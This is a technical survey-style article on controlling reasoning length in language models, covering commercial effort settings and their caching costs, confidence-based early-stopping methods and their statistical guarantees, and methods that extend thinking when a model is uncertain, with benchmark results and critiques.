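Commercial models increasingly use effort levels, coarse settings such as low, medium and high that influence how much a model thinks without fixing a number of tokens. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, has moved from token budgets to this system, as described in Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude. Models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 require the developer to set a thinking budget with the `budget_tokens` parameter. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still accept the parameter, but Anthropic plans to remove it. Opus 4.7 and later models reject it and use adaptive thinking, in which the model decides on each request whether to think and for how long. Amazon states that adaptive thinking reliably performs better than a fixed budget but gives no figures.

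Developers guide adaptive thinking through the effort level, which Anthropic first offered as a test feature with Claude Opus 4.5. Current models have five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, may skip it at medium, almost always thinks at high, and always thinks at xhigh and max.

Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The model determines the length, guided by the level the user chooses. The only hard limit is a separate parameter, `max_tokens`, which covers thinking and reply together. Setting it too low can therefore truncate the reply, and Anthropic advises a large value at high effort.

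Effort affects more than thinking. At a higher level, Claude reads more files, checks more of its work and goes further through a task before consulting the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. Effort can have little effect on the final reply, and Anthropic recommends controlling the reply length of Claude Fable 5.2 through the prompt.

The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as it does on Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic therefore tells developers to test several levels on their own tasks whenever they change models. Defaults also differ. Most Claude models use high effort by default, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 use medium. Developers cannot turn thinking off on Opus 5.5.

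An effort level works more like a token price than a budget. It reflects how much the user values a better answer, and the length can still vary with the question. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports results for Claude Fable 5 on the 50 hardest tasks of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark. The model scored 11.5% at low effort for $5.35 per task and 30.9% at max effort for $19.00. Each additional solved task therefore cost about $70, which is an estimate of the implied price.

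On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Fable 5.1 went from about 53% at $0.30 per question to about 61% at $2.23, an average of about $24 for each additional right answer. The last step, to max effort, added about half a point and raised the cost by 46%, or about $140 per additional right answer. Martin notes that this gain is within the random variation between runs, so it may not be real. Choosing a stronger model can save more money than choosing the right effort level. On a third benchmark, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost, partly because of lower prices.

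Other companies offer similar controls. OpenAI calls its parameter reasoning effort. Doubleword's *Reasoning effort*, which documents a service that accepts OpenAI's settings, lists seven levels from none to max, and support varies by model. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, which documents a programming library for several providers, lists a "thinking level" for Google's Gemini and reasoning effort for DeepSeek and xAI's Grok. The library translates its own six levels into each provider's settings. On Gemini, its lowest level becomes a thinking budget of zero.

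DeepSeek's models and Qwen3 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Whoever runs such a model also controls the software that generates the text, so they can cut off its thinking or insert an empty thinking block even if the maker provides no setting for this.

### Changing effort between requests

On many Claude models, raising the effort for hard requests and lowering it for easy ones in a long conversation loses the savings from prompt caching. With every request, the model has to process the whole conversation so far. Prompt caching stores the result so that the next request can reuse it at a fraction of the normal input price, but only if the beginning of the prompt is exactly the same. Anthropic inserts the effort level into the prompt ahead of the conversation, so changing the level invalidates the cache, and the model has to process the conversation again. Changing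 `budget_tokens` on older models has the same effect.

Martin reports that writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price. If reading from it costs a tenth of the input price, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token, then changing the effort level in a conversation of 100,000 tokens costs as much as 115,000 additional input tokens, or 23,000 output tokens. Lowering the effort for one easy request therefore saves money only if it cuts more than 23,000 output tokens, which is more than most easy requests use in total. The objective omits this cost because it counts only thinking tokens.

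On several newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, developers can change the effort level mid-conversation without invalidating the cache, by attaching the new level to a message. On models without this feature, Anthropic recommends keeping one level for the whole conversation and adding a sentence such as "Please think hard before responding" to the newest message when needed. Martin suggests changing the level when the cache is about to become invalid anyway, for instance when software replaces a long conversation with a summary.

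## Stopping when the model is confident

Early-stopping methods measure the model's confidence while it thinks and use it to decide when to stop, whereas a token budget has to be set by guessing how much thinking a question will need. Most of these methods leave the model's weights unchanged.

### The common loop

Nearly all of these methods run the same loop:

1. The model thinks until the next checkpoint, which may be a fixed number of tokens, the end of a paragraph or a word such as "Wait".
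2. The software computes a confidence score.
3. It compares the score with a threshold.
4. If the score passes, the software inserts the closing marker and the model answers. If not, the software discards any text that the check added, and the model continues from the same point.

Suppose the question is how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 9. The right answer is 45. The confidences and token counts in this table are invented, and the threshold is 0.95.

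| Checkpoint | Thinking tokens so far | Trial answer | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 28 | 0.52 | Continue |
| 2 | 450 | 55 | 0.81 | Continue |
| 3 | 700 | 45 | 0.93 | Continue |
| 4 | 950 | 45 | 0.98 | Stop |

The first trial answer leaves out numbers that contain a zero, and the second wrongly counts strings of digits that begin with a zero, such as 045. If the model would otherwise have thought for 2,400 tokens, stopping at the fourth checkpoint reduces the total to 990, including 10 for each trial answer. A threshold of 0.9 would have stopped the model one checkpoint earlier with the same answer, but a threshold of 0.8 would have stopped it at the second checkpoint with the wrong one.

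### Five ways to measure confidence

**The probability of a trial answer.** DEER, from Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, checks whenever the model writes a word such as "Wait". The software replaces that word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer of $n$ tokens. The confidence is the average probability of the most likely token at each position:

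$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \max_{a}\, p(a \mid q, \text{thinking so far}, a_{<t})$$

Averaging can hide uncertainty about an important token. If the model is certain of nine tokens in a ten-token answer but evenly split between two values for the remaining digit, $C$ is 0.95. *The Zero-Step Thinking* describes DEER as using a geometric mean instead, but that still gives 0.93. Each check also requires generating a trial answer, which takes few tokens for a number but many for a computer program. DEER can generate the trial answer and the next stretch of thinking in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

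**Agreement between successive trial answers.** Dynasor-CoT, from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, asks for a trial answer at fixed intervals, for example every 64 tokens. The prompt begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". If $y_k$ is the answer at checkpoint $k$, the score is the share of the last $w$ answers that match it:

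$$C_k = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_k]$$

In the example above, with $w = 3$, the score at the fourth checkpoint is 2/3, so a rule that requires full agreement does not stop until a third trial answer of 45. The software ignores trial answers that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm". Measuring agreement between trial answers does not require token probabilities, but generating the answers so often uses up part of the computation saved by stopping early.

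Certaindex extends the idea to systems that run several chains of thought on the same question. It groups $n$ chains by their answers and computes the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of the group sizes. The score is $(\log n - \mathcal{H})/\log n$, which is 1 if all chains agree and 0 if all differ. If six of eight chains agree on one answer and the other two on another, the score is 0.73. On questions the model could solve, higher scores correlated with less remaining work, with an average correlation of 0.52 and a range from 0.17 to 0.75 across settings. Fu and colleagues' serving system, Dynasor, uses the score to move computation between requests. It used up to 50% less computation at the same accuracy.

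**Entropy just after the closing marker.** Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, do without trial answers. After each paragraph of thinking, their software appends the closing marker and computes the entropy $E$ of the one token that would come next. This takes about as much computation as generating one extra token. The entropy usually starts high, falls, and levels off at about the point where accuracy levels off, so their rule looks for a steady value. It keeps a moving mean $M$ and variance $V$:

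$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M + \alpha E, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha (E-M)^2$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, these mainly reflect the last five paragraphs. Thinking stops when $V$, corrected for having started at zero, falls below a threshold. Entropy that settles at a high value also has low variance, so the rule can stop a model that is still uncertain. This saves tokens on questions the model will never solve, but it also stops a model that would have found the answer later. Wang and colleagues have no proof that this entropy must track accuracy. A separate small model can compute the entropy from the text alone, and they used a 1.5B model in this way to decide when to stop a 70B model.

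**Average entropy after a probe string.** EntroCut, from Yan, Liu and Wang (2026), in *EntroCut*, falls between DEER and EAT. At words such as "Wait", the software appends the closing marker and a phrase such as "So the final answer is", lets the model write $k$ tokens, and averages their entropies $H_i$:

$$\bar H = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H_i$$

Thinking stops if $\bar H$ is at or below a threshold. The checks used 50 to 124 tokens per question on average, about twice as many as DEER's in the same tests. The threshold varied with the model, and one benchmark required a further change. Like any measure of next-token entropy, $\bar H$ can also be high when the model strongly favours one answer but spreads its probability over several ways of phrasing it.

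**A probe on hidden states.** LYNX, from Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025), in *LYNX*, reads confidence from the numbers that the model computes internally for each token, its hidden states. When the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively", a small network called a probe takes the hidden states $z$ from three layers and estimates the chance that an answer given now would be right:

$$p = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

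To train the probe, the researchers had the model solve mathematics problems, forced an answer at every such word, and labelled each answer right or wrong. Once the probe is trained, a check needs no extra tokens. But each model needs its own probe and its own set of forced answers (from 2,800 training problems for a 1.5B model), and whoever runs the method needs access to the model's internals.

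### From a score to a decision

The simplest rule is to stop thinking once the model's confidence reaches a fixed threshold, as in DEER. The best threshold varies unpredictably between tasks and models, according to *The Zero-Step Thinking*. The rule also cannot end thinking in which confidence never reaches the threshold, and such thinking uses many tokens. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, found that Qwen3-4B used about 12,000 tokens on AIME questions it got right and more than 25,000 on those it got wrong.

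Their method, CoDE-Stop, therefore has two conditions for stopping. It uses the same kind of trial answer as DEER, with confidence $c_k$ at checkpoint $k$. The first condition is that $c_k$ reaches a rising threshold. With the published settings, the threshold is 0.925 at the first checkpoint and 0.95 from the second onwards, so for most of the thinking it is a fixed threshold after all. The second condition is that a degeneration score reaches a limit $\tau$:

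$$D_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big(1+\log\frac{T_k}{T_i}\Big)\,\mathbf{1}\big[2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55\big]$$

$T_i$ is the number of tokens written by checkpoint $i$. The expression $2c_i - c_{i-1}$ projects the latest change in confidence one step ahead. If confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the projection is 0.50 and the checkpoint counts as unstable, whereas a rise from 0.50 to 0.65 gives a projection of 0.80 and the checkpoint is not unstable. An unstable checkpoint at 1,000 tokens has a weight of 1 when it occurs and 3.3 by the time the model has written 10,000 tokens, so earlier unstable checkpoints count more.

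One trace shows what the second condition is for. The problem was to find the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. The model found 5694, repeated the same line about it more than 200 times, and ran to its limit of 32,768 tokens. 5694 is correct, so a forced stop would have saved most of the tokens and might have let the model give the right answer.

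However, the limit $\tau$ depends on the benchmark. Hosseini and colleagues tune it on 40 problems from AMC 2023, then scale it by the average number of reasoning steps on the target benchmark. For Qwen3-4B, this gives a limit of 0.9 on GSM8K and 5.3 on AIME. Every unstable checkpoint has a weight of at least 1, so a single one ends the thinking on GSM8K but has little effect on AIME. When a system receives mixed questions, it is unclear which limit to apply. The scaling therefore assumes some of the knowledge about difficulty that an adaptive method is supposed to provide.

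### Detecting the change to confidence

A single confident checkpoint may be a fluke. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) look for a lasting change instead. They measured the entropy of trial answers along chains of thought and found that it stayed high, then dropped abruptly. The drop came about a third of the way through the thinking on easy problems and just over halfway through on hard ones.

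To detect it, they use the cumulative sum (CUSUM) algorithm, a standard tool for noticing when a process has changed. From 100 example traces, they estimate how often each entropy value occurs before the drop ($f_0$) and after it ($f_1$). At each checkpoint with entropy $\mathcal{H}_i$, the software updates a running score:

$$S_i = \max\Big(0,\; S_{i-1} + \log\frac{f_1(\mathcal{H}_i)}{f_0(\mathcal{H}_i)}\Big)$$

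Thinking stops when $S_i$ reaches a threshold $h$. Suppose a low entropy adds 2 to the score, a high entropy subtracts 1, and $h = 4.6$. The sequence high, low, high, low, low then gives scores of 0, 2, 1, 3 and 5, so the model continues past the isolated low value at the second checkpoint and stops at the fifth.

A false alarm here means stopping while the model is still in the uncertain phase. If the change never comes, the method runs for at least $e^h$ checkpoints on average before a false alarm, or about 100 when $h = 4.6$. This bound on the average wait does not directly limit the probability of a false alarm on any one question. If false alarms occurred at a constant rate of 1 in 100 checkpoints, a model that stayed uncertain for 20 checkpoints would still have an 18% chance of stopping too soon.

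The classical proof also assumes that the measurements in each phase are independent, but successive entropies in one chain of thought are not. Xu and colleagues cite a result that such detectors still find the change under mild dependence, but this result is weaker than the numerical bound. The answer can also be wrong even when the alarm is correct. In their data, accuracy was below 20% before the change and above 60% after it, so many answers in the confident phase may still have been wrong.

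### What conformal calibration guarantees

LYNX sets its threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs no assumptions about the form of the data. One takes a calibration set of examples with known outcomes, gives each a score $s$, and chooses $q$ so that a share $1-\delta$ of the scores are at or below it. A new example then satisfies

$$\Pr(s_{\text{new}} \le q) \ge 1-\delta$$

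up to a small correction for the size of the calibration set. The condition is exchangeability: the new example must be as likely as any calibration example to have appeared in any position in the combined list. In practice, new questions have to come from the same kind of source as the calibration questions. The probability is an average over draws of the calibration set and the new example, so it promises nothing about a particular question or a particular type of question.

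The choice of calibration examples determines what the guarantee means for early stopping. A checkpoint is safe if an answer given there would be right. LYNX's equations use only safe checkpoints for calibration, with $s = 1-p$, and stop whenever $1-p \le q$. The paper concludes that at least a share $1-\delta$ of early stops will be right. However, the equations support only the claim that the rule will stop at a share of at least $1-\delta$ of the safe checkpoints. They don't limit how often it stops at unsafe ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 checkpoints are safe and $\delta = 0.05$. The guarantee would still hold if the rule stopped at 190 safe checkpoints and 190 unsafe ones, making half of all stops wrong.

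By the same equations, requiring more confidence increases $q$ and makes the rule stop sooner, but in the experiments higher confidence levels led to longer thinking. The paper's worked examples use a different rule that fits the experiments better, stopping only when the calibration rules out the label "unsafe". If this rule is calibrated on unsafe checkpoints, it stops at no more than a share $\delta$ of them. That limit is useful, but it doesn't determine what share of stops are right. With $\delta = 0.05$, the rule could stop at 40 of 800 unsafe checkpoints, and if it also stopped at only 60 safe ones, 40% of its stops would be wrong. The limit also applies to each checkpoint separately, so a model that passes 20 unsafe checkpoints before it reaches the answer could have a 64% chance of stopping at one of them if the errors were independent.

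Akgül and colleagues calibrate their thresholds once, on problems from the MATH dataset, and reuse them on other benchmarks. They acknowledge that this does not strictly meet the exchangeability condition, and they recommend recalibrating on a sample of the target questions when guarantees matter.

A user is more likely to care about the share of questions on which early stopping produces a wrong answer. Two related methods control this kind of risk directly, as *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) explains. If $R(\theta)$ is the risk at threshold $\theta$ and $\epsilon$ the highest risk the user will accept, the first method, Learn-then-Test, chooses a threshold $\hat\theta$ such that

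$$\Pr\big(R(\hat\theta) \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where the probability is over the choice of calibration questions. The second, conformal risk control, guarantees only that the expected risk is at most $\epsilon$, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold that exceeds it. As an illustration of the first, suppose the tolerance is 5% and there are 500 calibration questions. A threshold that causes 15 wrong early stops passes at 95% confidence, because a true risk of 5% would produce so few only about 2% of the time. A threshold that causes 20 does not pass, although 20 in 500 is only 4%. Comparing several thresholds requires a further correction.

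*Conformal Thinking* (2026) applies this approach to whole questions. The user sets the tolerated rate of wrong early stops, and a second threshold ends the thinking when the model is unlikely to solve the question within its maximum budget. This type of guarantee limits errors even when the confidence score is poor, but few tokens can then be saved. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore trains the model to give better confidence scores. On AMC problems, this kept accuracy closer to the chosen target and used fewer tokens at similar targets. Confidence that a model states in words worked less well because it takes only a few distinct values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

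### Results, with the trial answers counted

In DEER's first results, the 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from an average accuracy of 70.5% to 74.6% on four benchmarks with 37% fewer tokens, and the 1.5B model went from 34.1% to 36.9% with 31% fewer. Stopping early may have raised accuracy partly by making the models give an answer. Without DEER, the 1.5B model scored 5.6% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its outputs probably contained no readable answer. A later version of the paper, which covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks, reports chains of thought 19.1% to 80.1% shorter and accuracy 0.3% to 5.0% higher.

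Other groups have mostly found losses. Hosseini and colleagues allowed up to 32K tokens, forced an answer at the limit in every condition, and included tokens from discarded trial answers in the total. Each cell gives accuracy, then total tokens. The second model is an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and benchmark | Full thinking | DEER | EAT | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
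| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 96.7%, 1,668 | 96.4%, 778 | 96.7%, 1,639 | 95.8%, 721 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 95.3%, 4,878 | 94.8%, 2,862 | 93.0%, 3,871 | 94.0%, 2,723 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024–25 | 76.0%, 15,137 | 71.3%, 11,295 | 66.1%, 13,130 | 68.3%, 10,589 |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA Diamond | 65.2%, 8,447 | 56.0%, 3,799 | 58.3%, 6,533 | 54.2%, 3,116 |
| Distilled 8B, GSM8K | 90.7%, 1,840 | 89.5%, 1,322 | 90.7%, 1,870 | 88.2%, 1,032 |
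| Distilled 8B, MATH-500 | 88.4%, 4,576 | 85.2%, 2,762 | 79.4%, 3,577 | 83.4%, 2,491 |
| Distilled 8B, AIME 2024–25 | 37.6%, 14,461 | 35.0%, 12,616 | 34.3%, 13,472 | 34.6%, 11,621 |
| Distilled 8B, GPQA Diamond | 47.4%, 9,177 | 47.0%, 8,468 | 45.7%, 8,375 | 46.8%, 8,247 |

In Hosseini and colleagues' tests, DEER and CoDE-Stop halve the number of tokens Qwen3-14B uses on GSM8K with almost no loss of accuracy. On the harder benchmarks, every method loses several points. Wang and colleagues report that EAT saves 12% to 22% of tokens on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without harming accuracy. It did worse in Hosseini and colleagues' tests, but they had to choose its settings themselves.

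CoDE-Stop reports saving 25% to 50% of tokens, averaging the percentage saved on each benchmark and leaving out the tokens used for trial answers. If those tokens are included and the saving is calculated from the sum of the benchmarks' average token counts, it ranges from 19% to 43% across the four models tested. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 to 5.2 points. CoDE-Stop used fewer tokens than DEER on every model but was also slightly less accurate on every model, so these averages alone do not show which method is better.

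Discarded tokens matter far more for some other methods. Think-or-Not generates several candidate answers after every sentence to estimate the entropy of the answer. It reduced Qwen3-4B's thinking on AIME from 16,326 tokens to 14,130, but used 27,343 tokens in total when the candidates are included.

Checking whether to stop takes time, so these methods save less time than tokens. Xu and colleagues measured total inference time for one model on AIME 2025, which was 504 seconds with full thinking. DEER reduced tokens by 17% but time by only 9%, to 460 seconds. Dynasor-CoT reduced tokens by 12% and time by 2%, to 492 seconds, and change-point detection reduced tokens by 19% and time by 17%, to 419 seconds. Checking thus used up about half of DEER's saving and most of Dynasor-CoT's. Over three models and three benchmarks, change-point detection reduced tokens by about 10% and lowered average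 accuracy from 64.3% to 63.1%. DEER and Dynasor-CoT saved slightly fewer tokens and had lower average accuracy, at 59.8% and 58.7%.

Akgül and colleagues compared LYNX with DEER on a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and on QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba. They limited thinking to 13,000 tokens. DEER's token counts in this table exclude discarded trial answers.

| Model and benchmark | Full thinking | DEER | LYNX, confidence 0.95 | LYNX, confidence 0.80 |
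|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 76.0%, 1,751 | 69.1%, 716 | 78.8%, 1,060 | 76.8%, 591 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 68.0%, 6,091 | 66.8%, 2,446 | 76.2%, 3,930 | 70.2%, 2,427 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.3%, 13,427 | 20.0%, 9,154 | 23.3%, 13,004 | 23.3%, 8,502 |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 95.2%, 1,406 | 94.3%, 896 | 93.7%, 1,047 | 90.4%, 771 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 91.0%, 3,945 | 90.6%, 3,073 | 90.8%, 3,061 | 87.0%, 2,511 |
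| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 70.0%, 9,590 | 60.0%, 9,262 | 63.3%, 7,726 | 50.0%, 6,396 |

The small model gained up to 8 points, from 68.0% to 76.2%. The paper reports this as 12 points, but that is the relative change. The large model only lost accuracy at these settings, and it lost 20 points on AIME at a confidence level of 0.80. As with DEER, some of the gains come from weak starting points. An 8B Nemotron model from Nvidia rose from 65.0% to 85.5% on GSM8K while its tokens fell from 12,965 to 1,046, largely because it had been reaching the token limit without giving an answer. The probe also transferred to CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where QwQ-32B kept its accuracy with 46% fewer tokens at a confidence level of 0.80.

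With EntroCut, a 1.5B model used 8,295 tokens on AIME 2024 instead of 15,591, plus 111 for the confidence checks, and its accuracy fell from 29.2% to 28.8%. On AIME 2025, Yan and colleagues also tried stopping after a fixed number of tokens, which helps show how much the confidence signal contributes. The 7B model scored 38.1% with the entropy signal and 37.0% with the fixed cutoff, at almost the same length. With the signal, the 1.5B model scored 1.9 points higher and used 7% fewer tokens. Letting the 7B model continue to work in the answer section after the thinking stopped made a much larger difference. When it was forced to give the result immediately, its accuracy fell to 17.2%.

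### Reasoning that continues after the stop

The closing marker does not always end the reasoning. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for answers in which the software inserted a closing marker and the model later wrote another itself. With DEER, this happened in an average of 33.9% of cases across five benchmarks for QwQ-32B, 16.3% for a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 1.3% for Qwen3-14B. They found no second marker in the cases they examined where the model had closed the block unprompted.

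The text before the second marker looks like thinking. It contains words such as "Wait", which almost never appear after the second marker, and it tends to be longer when the early stop cut off more reasoning (a correlation of 0.67). When DEER removed over 90% of the thinking on MATH-500, about 40% of the 14B model's answers contained a second marker. If only thinking tokens were counted, these cases would appear to be the largest savings.

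Koh and colleagues reduced the effect by increasing the model's attention to the inserted marker while it answered. On MATH-500, this shortened the 14B model's average answer from about 835 tokens to 455, and overall accuracy stayed at about 87%. But on the questions where the model had resumed its reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. Some of the extra reasoning was evidently useful, which suggests DEER had stopped too early on those questions and the model had compensated by continuing to reason.

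### Confident and wrong

Every signal described here measures how settled the model is on an answer, and a model can settle on a wrong one. In the digit-sum example, once the model has written that there are 55 solutions, a trial answer mostly copies that number, so the confidence could well be 0.96 instead of 0.81. The model would then stop and answer 55, although a few hundred tokens later it would have written that a three-digit number cannot begin with zero.

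Agreement between trial answers has the same weakness. Fu and colleagues observe that trial answers stabilise whether or not they are correct, and they prove only that repeated agreement converges on the answer the full chain of thought would have given. Agreement is therefore a sound reason to stop only if it lasts long enough to rule out a later correction, because further thinking would then not change the answer.

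Waiting longer before trusting the model does not solve the problem. Hosseini and colleagues found that confidence rises over time even on traces that end in a wrong answer. Right and wrong traces differ most in the early steps, and later their confidences overlap. High confidence late in a trace is therefore weaker evidence of a right answer than the same confidence near the start.

Stopping at a confident wrong answer reduces accuracy only when the model would have corrected it. If another 10,000 tokens would have led to the same wrong answer, stopping saves those tokens without lowering accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, DEER's threshold stopped Qwen3-14B after fewer than half its usual tokens, and accuracy fell by 9 points, so on at least 9% of the questions the remaining thinking would have led to the right answer. The multiple-choice format may have contributed to the drop, because a trial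 answer is a single letter, and a model can easily give one letter a high probability.

The Qwen3 models are known to be overconfident in this way. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that DEER therefore also requires the model to generate the closing marker unprompted after the trial answer. On MATH-500, using only this second condition gave higher accuracy than using only the confidence score. The paper attributes this to models learning in training to close the block when they judge an answer to be right.

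### Stopping before the first step

*The Zero-Step Thinking* tests whether the same signals can be used to decide when to skip thinking altogether. It gives models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 a thinking block that is either empty or contains a stock sentence saying that the thinking is finished, then computes each method's confidence at that point. If the confidence is high enough, the model answers without thinking.

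Deciding whether to think at all proved much harder than stopping partway. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DEER cut the 7B model's tokens on MATH-500 by 44% when used to stop reasoning early, but by only 5% when used to decide whether to reason. Accuracy did not fall in either case. FlashThink uses a separate model to judge whether the reasoning so far is sufficient, and the judgement was always that it was not, so thinking was never skipped. With Dynasor-CoT, the 7B model skipped thinking on 53% of GPQA questions, and accuracy fell from 47.5% to 31.3%. Skipping the same share at random would have given about 32.5%.

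Signals from inside the model, such as DEER's token probabilities or a probe on hidden states, generally worked better than prompts, but no method was always best. With the 1.5B model, all of them beat choosing a mode at random, but with the 7B model, even the best one sometimes did worse. These comparisons probably overstate how well the methods based on internal signals work, because the researchers chose their thresholds by hand after seeing the results. The confidence scores were also poorly calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 8 to 64 percentage points, depending on the method, model and benchmark.

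With the 32B model, there were few tokens left to save. The model often reasoned in the answer section when it was given a thinking block that was already closed. On AIME 2025, it used 13,933 tokens with the block closed, compared with 11,155 when it was free to think, and it solved fewer problems with the block closed.

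## Thinking longer when the model is uncertain

Extension makes a model think further when it would otherwise have answered. It reverses early stopping by keeping the thinking block open when entropy is high, rather than closing it when entropy is low. The model may continue the same chain of thought, make a second attempt or branch into several attempts.

### Inserting "Wait"

The idea of replacing the closing marker with "Wait" comes from *s1*, a 2025 paper by Muennighoff and colleagues. The software makes this replacement a set number of times or until the thinking reaches a set length, without checking whether the model is uncertain. Muennighoff and colleagues reported that accuracy rose with longer thinking, but Ghosal and colleagues found that accuracy eventually fell as they added more "Waits".

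They attribute even the early gains to greater variance in the model's answers. In their simplified explanation, an answer is a number drawn from a bell curve with variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, and the reward is a bell curve around the right answer with variance $\sigma_r^2$. If $d$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves and $v$ is the sum of their variances, the expected reward is

$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2v)}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}$$

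Suppose the model's typical answer is 3 units from the right one and $\sigma_r = 1$. The expected reward is 0.030 when $\sigma_\pi^2 = 1$, peaks at 0.081 when $\sigma_\pi^2 = 8$, and falls to 0.038 when $\sigma_\pi^2 = 99$. Raising the variance from 1 to 8 helps because more answers land near the right one, although the model is no better at the problem. If the typical answer is within $\sigma_r$ of the right one, more variance only lowers the expected reward.

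To test this, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy. With a 1.5B model on MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 at 2,657 thinking tokens to 0.12 at 4,983, and accuracy rose by 1.5%. At 16,109 tokens, entropy was 3.0 and accuracy 78.3%, compared with 83.2% for normal thinking. These results fit their explanation but do not prove that variance caused the early gains, since the extra thinking may also have corrected real mistakes. One could distinguish variance from correction by checking whether the model's most common answer becomes right more often, because variance alone would not change which answer is most common.

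These results also suggest that a rule that adds "Wait" until entropy falls may never stop if each "Wait" makes the answers more varied.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend using the tokens for several independent chains of thought and taking a majority vote. On GSM8K, extending one chain from 385 tokens to about 16,000 lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy by 11.8 points, while dividing the same number of tokens among separate chains raised it by 10.1 points.

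### A second pass after an uncertain answer

A more selective system lets the model answer once, then asks again only if the first attempt was uncertain. If $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$ of a first attempt with $T$ tokens, the system makes a second pass when

$$\bar H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t > \tau$$

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested this trigger by giving every question a second pass and then comparing the most uncertain 20% of first attempts with the rest. The second prompt added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." They used a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, which they trained with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. The mathematics test was MATH-500. The table gives accuracy on the first and second passes.

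| Task | Most uncertain 20% | Other 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.7% → 35.1% | 35.9% → 41.8% |
| Crosswords | 8.6% → 9.6% | 9.9% → 10.3% |
| Rush Hour | 0.03% → 0.02% | 0.02% → 0.04% |

In mathematics, the uncertain fifth gained 15.4 points and the rest gained 5.8. Reconsidering only the uncertain fifth would therefore give roughly 40% of the total improvement with 20% of the second passes. Trying again probably does not fully explain the gain, because a second attempt with the same prompt would on average be no more accurate than the first.

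Second passes also change some right answers to wrong ones. In the main mathematics comparison of 320,000 pairs of attempts, they corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The effect on accuracy depends on the model, with a gain of 6.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and a loss of 4.2 points for Llama 3.1-8B.

The evidence that entropy identifies which questions to reconsider is mixed. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also estimated how well entropy predicts a right second answer after controlling for the problem and whether the first answer was right. Entropy predicted almost nothing for both Qwen models, and for Llama, a right second answer was slightly less likely when entropy was higher. In a smaller experiment with three other reconsideration prompts, however, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a right second answer by 2.2 to 2.5. That experiment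 had only 500 pairs per prompt, compared with 464,000 in the larger analysis of the same model.

Even if the larger analysis is correct, entropy can still be a useful trigger for longer thinking. In practice, the correct answer is unknown, and entropy may help mainly by indicating that the first answer is probably wrong.

The model's own changes of approach are a poor substitute for this trigger. In mathematics, the 1.5B model was right 14.4% of the time when it changed approach partway through, and 32.7% of the time otherwise. The gap was smaller among the most uncertain attempts, but changing approach still did not help.

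### A large gain on multiple-choice questions

Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, computes the entropy of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, instead of averaging over the whole response. The second prompt repeats the question, includes the first answer, and tells the model to discard that answer and work from first principles. The trigger is

$$H(P) > \tau_H \quad \text{or} \quad \max_i P_i < \tau_P$$

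where $P_i$ is the probability of option $i$. Sun tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of professional and academic knowledge with ten options per question. A second pass on 61% of the questions raised accuracy from 60.7% to 84.0%. A second pass on every question gave 84.4%, while choosing 61% of the questions at random would have given about 75%.

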